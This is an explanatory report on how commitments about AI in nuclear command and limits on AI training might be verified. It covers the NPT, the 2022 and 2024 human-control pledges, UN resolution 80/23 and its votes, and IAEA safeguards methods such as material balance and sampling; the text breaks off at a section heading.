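# Verifying AI commitments when nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states withhold information

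## What would have to be verified, and why states withhold the evidence

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment. Governments have verified limits on nuclear material and missiles for decades. They have also begun to make commitments about artificial intelligence (AI), but no inspection system exists yet to verify them.

These commitments are of two kinds. In a human-control commitment, a state promises that humans, not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The presidents of the United States and China agreed on that principle in November 2024, and a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution addressed the subject. The other kind limits the training or use of advanced AI and exists mostly as proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes possible rules that would require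 developers to stop training a large model once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark, or to get an independent safety auditor's approval before any training run with high-risk characteristics.

Human control over nuclear launch decisions depends on procedures and software inside the command systems of nine states, so inspectors have nothing to count. Large-scale AI training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres, many of them privately owned and some in states without nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear state can therefore only observe from outside when a commitment concerns launch decisions, but it may have to admit inspectors to data centres on its own territory when a commitment concerns training.

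### The two classes of state

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition, and all other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. Four more nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty: India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that these nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

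Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive such weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

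Non-nuclear-weapon states must open their reactors to inspectors under the treaty. Article III requires no comparable access from the five nuclear-weapon states, and the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty have no obligations under it. Progress on the disarmament that Article VI promised in return has been slow. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document.

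### From warning to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that NC3 in the United States is made up of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reconstructs from open sources how a warning travels through NC3.

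A satellite with infrared sensors picks up the heat of a rocket launch. The US system raises an alert only when at least one other independent kind of sensor, such as a ground radar, has also detected the missile. Software merges the tracks, characterises the attack and sends the alert to command centres, where officers compare it with other sources. The President, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, then joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2021). Decision-support programs set out options and their consequences. Once the President has chosen, another system composes the authenticated order to the forces. All this has to happen within the missile's flight time, which is around 30 minutes from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense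 Primer* (2020) cites analysts who estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes of that time.

AI could enter at almost any point along this chain. Saltini and colleagues expect it mainly in warning, where it could help tell warheads from decoys, and in decision support, where it could recommend courses of action within moments. They also foresee software that re-ranks targets as intelligence arrives and routes messages through networks under attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries more about AI outside the chain, in intelligence sensors, conventional weapon systems and the language models that analysts use. These can all influence what a leader believes in a crisis without the leader knowing that AI was involved. People also tend to over-trust machines, especially under time pressure.

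Outsiders can't easily establish how far states have integrated AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Kristensen and Korda wrote in 2026 that AI clearly now contributes to the development and operation of many such systems, though they report that it is assumed to do mostly supporting work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators. The word "directly" may explain part of the difference. The later account is the better guide, but it still relies on an assumption about systems that all nine nuclear-armed governments keep secret.

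States generally agree that humans should keep control, but they have no consensus on how to define it, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. What an inspector must see depends on the definition. Verifying that no AI system can issue a launch order involves the last step in the launch process, while verifying that AI does not distort the leader's judgement involves every step, including the satellites and anything before them.

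### What each side hides

Warhead designs would help another state build a bomb and could show an adversary how a weapon might fail. Knowledge of weak points in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be even more useful to an attacker, who could cut the few links that retaliation depends on or send false information through them. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so exposing their weak points would also weaken the United States in a conventional war. An opponent who saw targeting plans would know which sites to move, harden or defend.

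AI developers have different secrets to protect. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it can do, so anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Training algorithms could let a rival reach the same result with less computing power. Training data may be personal, proprietary or secret. Workloads, the jobs running in a data centre, can reveal a company's next product or an intelligence agency's current interest. Baker expects chip users to resist verification because they fear spies and saboteurs, and notes that even a data centre's location can be sensitive. He thinks these fears are manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, but only if someone first develops secure ways to inspect AI chips that keep users' data private.

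Some of this secrecy is a legal duty. A nuclear-weapon state that showed warhead drawings to an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state would very plausibly breach Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspector's government might breach Article II by asking for them. The two governments cannot waive these obligations because an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. The clause on helping non-nuclear-weapon states does not apply when an American shows a Russian the same drawings, but national law still does. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. A legislature can change such a law without other countries' agreement.

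Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers less than its frequent mention suggests. Handing over launch codes would transfer control of a weapon, but explaining in general terms how early-warning software works would hardly help anyone build or acquire one. Article I ordinarily doesn't apply to model weights and workloads.

Governments withhold the rest by choice, and they have recently disclosed less. The United Kingdom announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the numbers of its nuclear weapons, and France decided in March 2026 to stop disclosing the size of its arsenal. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 without a successor, which ended the official declarations that Kristensen and Korda had used for their estimates. All four governments had released such figures before, so non-proliferation law did not prevent disclosure.

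### The trade-off between transparency and security

The party under inspection, or host, can have good reason to refuse access even when it is keeping its word. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement must make the host's conduct transparent enough for the inspector to catch cheating, but must also leave the host secure, because what inspectors learn may help their government attack or out-arm it. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even though both would have been better off with one.

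They express this as a bargaining model. In slightly condensed notation, the host will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation. Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, G is what the weapon would be worth to the host compared with its position after discovery, k is the cost of the work, and δ discounts the next round. The left side is the deterrent: S is the value that the deal saves by preventing an arms race or war, and τ is the chance that the inspector detects work that has not yet succeeded. Security adds another condition:

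1 + δA + E ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the inspector could expect from conflict, using the knowledge it has gained. E is what the host could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The 1 stands for the stakes of the current round, and the right side for the stakes of all rounds together. If the two sides could together get more by leaving than the whole dispute is worth, no division of the stakes will persuade both to stay.

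An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Let δ = 0.9, which makes the total stakes 10, and let λ = 0.2 and k = 0.1. Without a deal, there is an arms race worth 6 to the inspector and 2 to the host. It wastes the remaining 2, so S = 2. A host that obtained the weapon would have 8. E is then 2.78. Suppose also that inspections reduce the host's prospects in a conflict by as much as they improve the inspector's.

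| | No inspection | Inspecting an isolated plant | Inspecting a command centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection (τ) | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Conflict value: inspector / host | 6 / 2 | 6.5 / 1.5 | 7.5 / 0.5 |
| Deterrent against temptation | 0.65 < 0.98 | 1.37 > 1.07 | 1.37 > 1.25 |
| Joint value of walking out (limit: 10) | does not arise | 9.63 | 10.53 |
| Result | No deal: the host would cheat | Deal | No deal: the host is not secure |

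Inspectors are equally good at catching cheating in a plant and in a command centre, but the two sites differ in what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman call these secrets "colocated" with the thing under inspection.

Iraq is the paper's starkest case. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office charged with hiding his weapons programmes. That office also protected his life, at a time when the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, and officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The model assumes that both sides know all the stakes, but Washington did not know how dangerous inspections seemed to Iraq's government. This is a reason to treat a state's refusal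 of inspections as weak evidence of cheating.

Better procedures can reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators later agreed on narrower measures, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union might still have been able to hide some violations, but both sides considered the plan good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

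Other scholars emphasize domestic politics more than espionage. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would satisfy them are unsafe for the other side. That is plausible for the negotiations they examine, but there are too few of these to show how often it holds.

On this theory, human control looks like the harder of the two AI commitments to verify. Satellites cannot show what a program does, so inspectors would need inside access, and the software they would want to read could also reveal weaknesses to an attacker. Data centres are larger and often civilian, which should make access less dangerous, but a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether the host complies. Both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows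 why a host might not. Employing nationals of non-nuclear-weapon states as monitors would also raise the Article I problem again wherever they could see warhead designs.

### Verification and confidence-building

Where no form of inspection is acceptable, states can still take confidence-building measures, such as notifications or exchanges of doctrine, which reduce mistrust without proving compliance. One way to tell these measures from verification is to ask whether a state that was breaking its commitment could take them just as easily. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". A state with an automated launch system could have made the same statement. Other governments can learn American policy from his testimony and quote it back later, but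 they cannot learn from it how the system works.

The 1987 missile sensor counted as verification because it would have detected a banned missile leaving the factory. Verification does not require inspectors on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first limits on strategic missiles largely by satellite, without visiting each other's bases. An on-site visit may prove very little if the host chooses which rooms the inspectors see.

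## The pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2026

At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control over the systems that direct these weapons, and none of the six voted for it. The resolution went further than their pledges, which each state had worded itself.

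### The statements of 2022 and 2024

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a paper for that year's Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the periodic meeting at which the treaty's parties review how it is working. The three governments repeated this wording at the UN in *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered for all of them.

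Because the promise includes the word "informing", it could cover nearly every step from sensor to launch. A satellite warning and a list of strike options both inform a president's decision, and transmitting the order executes it. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". "Involvement" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who merely passes on a computer's assessment is involved.

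In May 2024 Paul Dean of the US State Department told reporters that the United States would welcome the same declaration from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September, 60 countries at a conference in Seoul on responsible military AI signed a statement affirming human control where AI is used in nuclear command. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only permanent members of the Security Council to sign, according to a policy briefing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology.

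China accepted a narrower formula two months later. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only the decision itself, not the steps before or after it. A state could keep this promise while letting software alone judge whether an attack was under way, as long as a person then chose the response.

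Both statements are political and have no legal force. Neither defines human control or requires governments to report on how they keep their word, and a new government can drop them. The United States under Donald Trump reaffirmed the 2022 promise by joining the restatement of October 2025, but that restatement does not mention the agreement between Biden and Xi.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

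In 2025, non-nuclear states put their own version of the pledge to a vote in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Mexico began consultations in July. Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted the draft to the Assembly in October, and Bolivia, Brazil and others later joined them.

In the first of the resolution's four operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. The Assembly does not name the states it is addressing, but only nuclear-armed states have such systems.

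In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies on NC3 systems that use AI. The policies should affirm that these systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and should put that principle into operation. The Assembly also asks governments to tell relevant forums how they do this, but reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so each government can withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

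It is unclear which states paragraph 2 addresses. If the drafters meant only the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, it does not apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, although India and North Korea both called themselves nuclear-weapon states in the same UN debate. Among the five, Russia is the clearest target, because in the preamble the Assembly takes note of statements by the other four. Those four may not have done enough either, since a sentence in a summit statement affirming human control hardly counts as a published doctrine that puts it into operation.

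Paragraph 3 stresses the urgent need for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and leaves it to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop them. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

None of the resolution's paragraphs provides a way to check compliance. Mexico's delegate introduced the draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, and said it had no budgetary implications and proposed no mechanism or new process, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind states, so even the word "demands" has only political weight.

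On 31 October 2025, the day it voted on Mexico's draft, the committee also approved a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, by 167 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The group is to hold four two-week sessions between January 2027 and September 2029. According to UN Transcripts' record of that day, Pakistan voted for the group but warned that such work presupposes treaty obligations, agreed definitions and verification mandates, and that none of these exist yet. The warning applies even more to human control. Disarmament inspectors would at least know what a warhead is, but resolution 80/23 does not define "human control" or "oversight", so it gives inspectors no definition by which to judge a command system.

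Two hypothetical systems show how much a pledge's coverage depends on its wording. In the first, software issues an attack warning that no officer has checked, and the leader then decides what to do. In the second, the leader decides and software transmits the order to the forces with no human in between. The table gives a plain reading of the three texts, though their signatories might dispute it.

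| | 2022 statement | November 2024 statement | Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | France, United Kingdom, United States | China, United States | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
| What humans must control | Critical actions that inform or execute the decision | The decision to use nuclear weapons | NC3 systems as a whole |
| Software declares an attack | Breach, if the step is "critical" | No breach | Breach, unless a human oversees the system |
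| Software carries the order | Breach, if the step is "critical" | No breach | Breach, unless a human oversees the system |

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions; 22 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

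| State | Vote, December 2025 | Public statement that humans will decide |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | With the United States, 2024 |
| France | Against | 2022, repeated 2025 |
| India | Abstained | When explaining its vote, 2025 |
| Israel | Against | None in its speech of 30 October 2025 |
| North Korea | Against | None in its speech of 30 October 2025 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | When explaining its vote, 2025 |
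| Russia | Against | None in its speech of 30 October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Against | 2022, repeated 2025 |
| United States | Against | 2022 and 2024, repeated 2025 |

Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate objected to separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider subject of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion to take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because it touches on extremely sensitive matters. The delegate also called the draft premature, arguing that states have not agreed on what artificial intelligence or human control means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

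The point about definitions is a good one, and some states friendlier to the text also made it. India complained of concepts without a common understanding. Switzerland voted in favour but regretted that the draft did not address what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But the point is weaker as a reason to vote against the text, because paragraph 3 calls for states to develop the "common understandings" that Russia found missing. Russia's real disagreement seems to be about who should develop them, since Mexico and Austria would have little say in talks held mainly among nuclear-armed states.

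The only reason France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave for not supporting the draft was that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They added that they remained committed to human control. The draft's preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, its verification and the reduction of nuclear risk. It does not mention better early warning or more reliable communications, which a nuclear-armed state might want from AI.

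Other governments shared this complaint but did not vote against the draft. Australia, an American ally, wanted it to say more about the opportunities but voted in favour. Its delegate welcomed a "demand signal" for human control and for openness about nuclear doctrine. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, though it praised Mexico's efforts and offered to keep talking. Switzerland also thought the draft could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

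Mennesson and Harjani offer another explanation in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper from the Singapore research school RSIS. They suggest that nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. This fits the two texts, because a government that had accepted paragraph 2 would face questions each year about its published doctrine, while its 2022 promise doesn't require it to say anything more.

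Votes on a companion resolution about military AI in general suggest that the three Western governments did not all have the same motive. The Assembly adopted it on the same day by 167 votes to 5. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi and the United States opposed it, but France and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained. It covers "opportunities and challenges", so the French and British complaint about balance in the nuclear text may well have been sincere. The United States objected more broadly. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation saw the companion text as the beginning of a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Washington had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

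China's reasons are less clear. Mennesson and Harjani write only that its reasons resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states. On 30 October, when opposing a Japanese draft on disarmament, China's delegate argued that transparency measures should be voluntary and need not be uniform, because states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security. The same objection would apply to a request to publish doctrine on nuclear command.

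Pakistan agreed that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it considered the draft too narrow, because AI in decision-support tools and autonomous weapons outside the command system could also escalate a conflict between nuclear-armed neighbours. It also found the draft too demanding, because nuclear-armed states have different practices on publishing sensitive information about NC3. Pakistan abstained on the draft as a whole but voted for paragraph 4, which kept the subject on the agenda, and for the preamble's passage on the technical weaknesses of AI.

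India likewise affirmed that humans would take the decision. It abstained because it thinks AI in nuclear command is a very complex subject that needs more deliberation, expects AI could improve these systems, and does not want states to stigmatise a whole technology. Israel and North Korea spoke about other drafts on 30 October but did not mention this one.

### The case for the resolution

Mexico argued that governments had often raised the danger in disarmament meetings and that the Assembly had to begin dealing with it. Its delegate said that failing to do so could lead to a catastrophic scenario. Mexico also presented human control as a stopgap until complete nuclear disarmament, which it considered the only real guarantee.

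Zimbabwe worried that a text about safer control of nuclear weapons might seem to permit their use, and said that its vote gave no such permission. It wanted nuclear-weapon states to account for their conduct to all countries through the NPT's review conferences. Iran supported the draft as a step towards transparency about how these states approach their arsenals. These governments were asking for information as well as safety, and the nuclear-armed states resisted the request for information more.

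Several supporters considered the result too weak. Egypt's delegate praised Mexico's consultations but regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because they consider the risks already real. Switzerland thought the revisions improved the text and broadened support. Both views may be right, since the softer text won 118 votes but the revisions did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

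The preamble's passage on technical weaknesses had the least support of the parts the committee voted on separately, with 94 votes in favour, 8 against and 47 abstentions. It lists malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and hallucinations (the confident errors of some AI systems) as weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Switzerland abstained. It considered malfunction and intrusion to be risks of any digital system, and thought the wording might exaggerate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident.

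Switzerland's distinction matters for verifying such a commitment. Paragraph 1 covers all nuclear command systems, so an inspector would not have to decide whether a program counts as AI. Paragraph 2 covers only systems that integrate AI, so the inspector would have to make that decision without an agreed definition.

### What followed in 2026

In paragraph 3, the Assembly had pointed to meetings of treaty parties as one place to continue the work. The obvious candidate was the NPT Review Conference, which brings together the five nuclear-weapon states and nearly all the states that supported the resolution. It ended in May 2026 without consensus and failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), so the accounting that Zimbabwe had hoped for did not take place there.

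The five nuclear-weapon states also have their own forum, a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that began in 2009. It would suit Russia, which wants to keep discussion of AI and nuclear weapons among states with nuclear weapons. But the Future of Life Institute reported in February 2025 that the dialogue did not cover the subject. The five consult in private, so they could have added it since then without outsiders knowing.

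*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published in April by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, judged the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Little in the First Committee's session that autumn contradicted this assessment. On 27 October, the committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and France and the United States abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Japan's resolution refers to the failed Review Conference and calls on nuclear-weapon states to fully meet their disarmament obligations.

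AI in nuclear command was on the provisional agenda for the same session. Press coverage does not establish whether the committee voted on a successor to resolution 80/23. In November a different committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). That draft, which is easy to mistake for a successor to 80/23, calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and explicitly excludes military uses.

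For a few weeks, the most likely place for a new pledge was Shenzhen, where the presidents of China, Russia and the United States were to meet during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, summarising reports in the *South China Morning Post* and elsewhere, wrote that the three governments were discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear command and prevent automated decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Russia was cautious because formal restrictions could limit its military freedom of action. China and the United States had already agreed in 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the main gain from repeating that commitment would have been Russia's agreement.

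The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met on 19 November 2026 and issued a declaration with four points, none of which mentions AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear war. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

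Russian resistance could explain the omission and would be consistent with Moscow's vote a year earlier. But the reports were second-hand accounts of a draft agenda, and the three governments may have dropped the subject for other reasons or never come close to agreeing on it. They could still raise it in the dialogue they promised, though the declaration sets no date or agenda for those talks.

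## How IAEA safeguards check states and protect their secrets

No inspector checks the pledges of human control, but the IAEA has inspected nuclear material since 1962, when it started work in Japan, Finland and the Congo and at four American reactors. The agency and its member states have since had to work out in detail how foreigners can inspect a sensitive plant without exposing its secrets.

The NPT left the procedures for safeguards open. Nearly 50 governments negotiated a model agreement, document INFCIRC/153, in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how it works. Specialists call agreements based on this model "comprehensive" because they cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Earlier agreements covered only particular items,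 such as a reactor that a foreign supplier wanted the IAEA to monitor.

### From declaration to inspection

The state first declares its nuclear material and where it is held. It also fills in a design questionnaire for each plant, and inspectors check the answers against the building. The agency, the state and the operator then agree on an inspection plan. They divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure everything that enters or leaves, and choose the points where inspectors may also measure it.

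Routine inspections cover only these agreed points and may take only an agreed amount of inspectors' time. Inspectors make ad hoc visits to check a state's first declaration, or material about to cross a border. If the agency considers its information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to undeclared places. It must consult the state first. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

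On a routine visit, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count containers, weigh some of them and measure their radiation. They also take samples for chemical analysis by the agency's own laboratory or a network of national ones. The network gives states some protection against a biased result from a single laboratory.

In complicated plants, the IAEA has often had to rely on the operator's instruments. Carlson and colleagues report that the agency therefore had to develop ways to authenticate them so that it could still reach independent conclusions. Without authentication, an inspector who copied a reading from the host's display would only be repeating the host's declaration.

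### How much, and how soon

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity to set how large a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the smallest mass that can explode. The agency also sets a timeliness goal for detecting a loss of each material, based on how long a state would need to turn that material into a form usable in a weapon.

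| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), separated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The agency bases its timeliness goals on the pessimistic assumption that a state which diverts material may already have a secret plant ready to process it. It therefore designs inspections to detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant within the period in the table. Inspectors can thus check a promise not to divert plutonium against a set quantity and deadline, but neither yet exists for checking the promise of human control over nuclear weapons.

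### What a material balance can miss

At the end of each accounting period, the operator takes a physical inventory and works out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Even when no material has been diverted, the gap is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and vessels. The inspector has to decide whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. This is easy in a small plant. If 100 kg of plutonium pass through in a year and the uncertainty is 1%, the error is about 1 kg, so a loss of 8 kg is obvious.

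A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate. At that scale, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is taken, it must ignore any gap below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only to about 6%. The agency would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, or nearly 33 significant quantities. For the same chance of detecting an 8 kg theft, the operator would have to cut the uncertainty to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the throughput.

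More frequent accounting makes a sudden theft easier to detect. In one month, 667 kg pass through the plant and the 1% comes to less than 7 kg, so the agency would detect a single removal of 8 kg about a third of the time. But if a thief took two-thirds of a kilogram each month instead, the chance of an alarm in any month would again be 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

The agency has known about this problem for decades. Carlson and colleagues record that expert groups wrote special guidelines for plants that would process too much material for accountancy to detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year. At these plants, seals and cameras have to provide some of the assurance that accountancy cannot.

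### Choosing which items to check

Much nuclear material sits in separate containers or fuel assemblies, and inspectors don't have to measure every one. They can draw a random sample large enough to make it unlikely that a theft would escape them. Let N be the number of items in a store, d the number that the host has falsified and β the chance of missing all of these that the agency will accept. If inspectors pick n items, each falsified one escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β gives

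n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The number of falsified items depends on how much each one holds. In a store of 1,000 cans with 160 g of plutonium each, a thief must empty 50 to get 8 kg. For a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives about 58 checks. The result changes sharply if the cans are larger:

| Plutonium in each can | Cans emptied to get 8 kg | Cans to check out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 g | 50 | about 58 |
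| 2 kg | 4 | about 527 |
| 8 kg | 1 | 950 |

A thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 500 small cans. Six random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cans, but inspectors would detect the theft only if their instrument could measure a loss of 16 g from 160 g. Inspectors therefore measure many items quickly to find empty cans, and a few slowly and precisely to find smaller losses.

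Sampling also limits what the host must show. In a store of 1,000 cans, an inspector who measures 58 can be fairly confident that nobody has emptied 50, without opening the other 942. The method fails if the host can predict which cans the inspectors will pick, or can refill a can after they have picked it.

### Between visits

Inspectors leave seals and cameras behind so that they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement. Cameras record, for example, whether someone has moved fuel out of a storage pond. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used almost 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The agency also collected nearly 1,000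 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors knew at the last measurement, so they lose much of their value when inspectors lose access. After the war of June 2025, the agency could not inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the fighting, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In September 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports his warning that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%. Satellite images could show damage to a building, but not how much uranium remained inside.

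Environmental swabs help find undeclared activities because handling nuclear material leaves traces that are very hard to clean away. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. Grossi told the IAEA board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, which they had visited in 2019 and 2020. The agency had been asking Iran to explain the particles ever since. Such a particle is evidence that processed uranium, or something contaminated with it, was present, but does not by itself establish who brought it there or why.

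A dust swab can also reveal more than the inspector set out to learn. Isotopes in the dust may show how highly a plant enriches uranium, which a government with a military programme might well want to hide.

### The conclusion about the state

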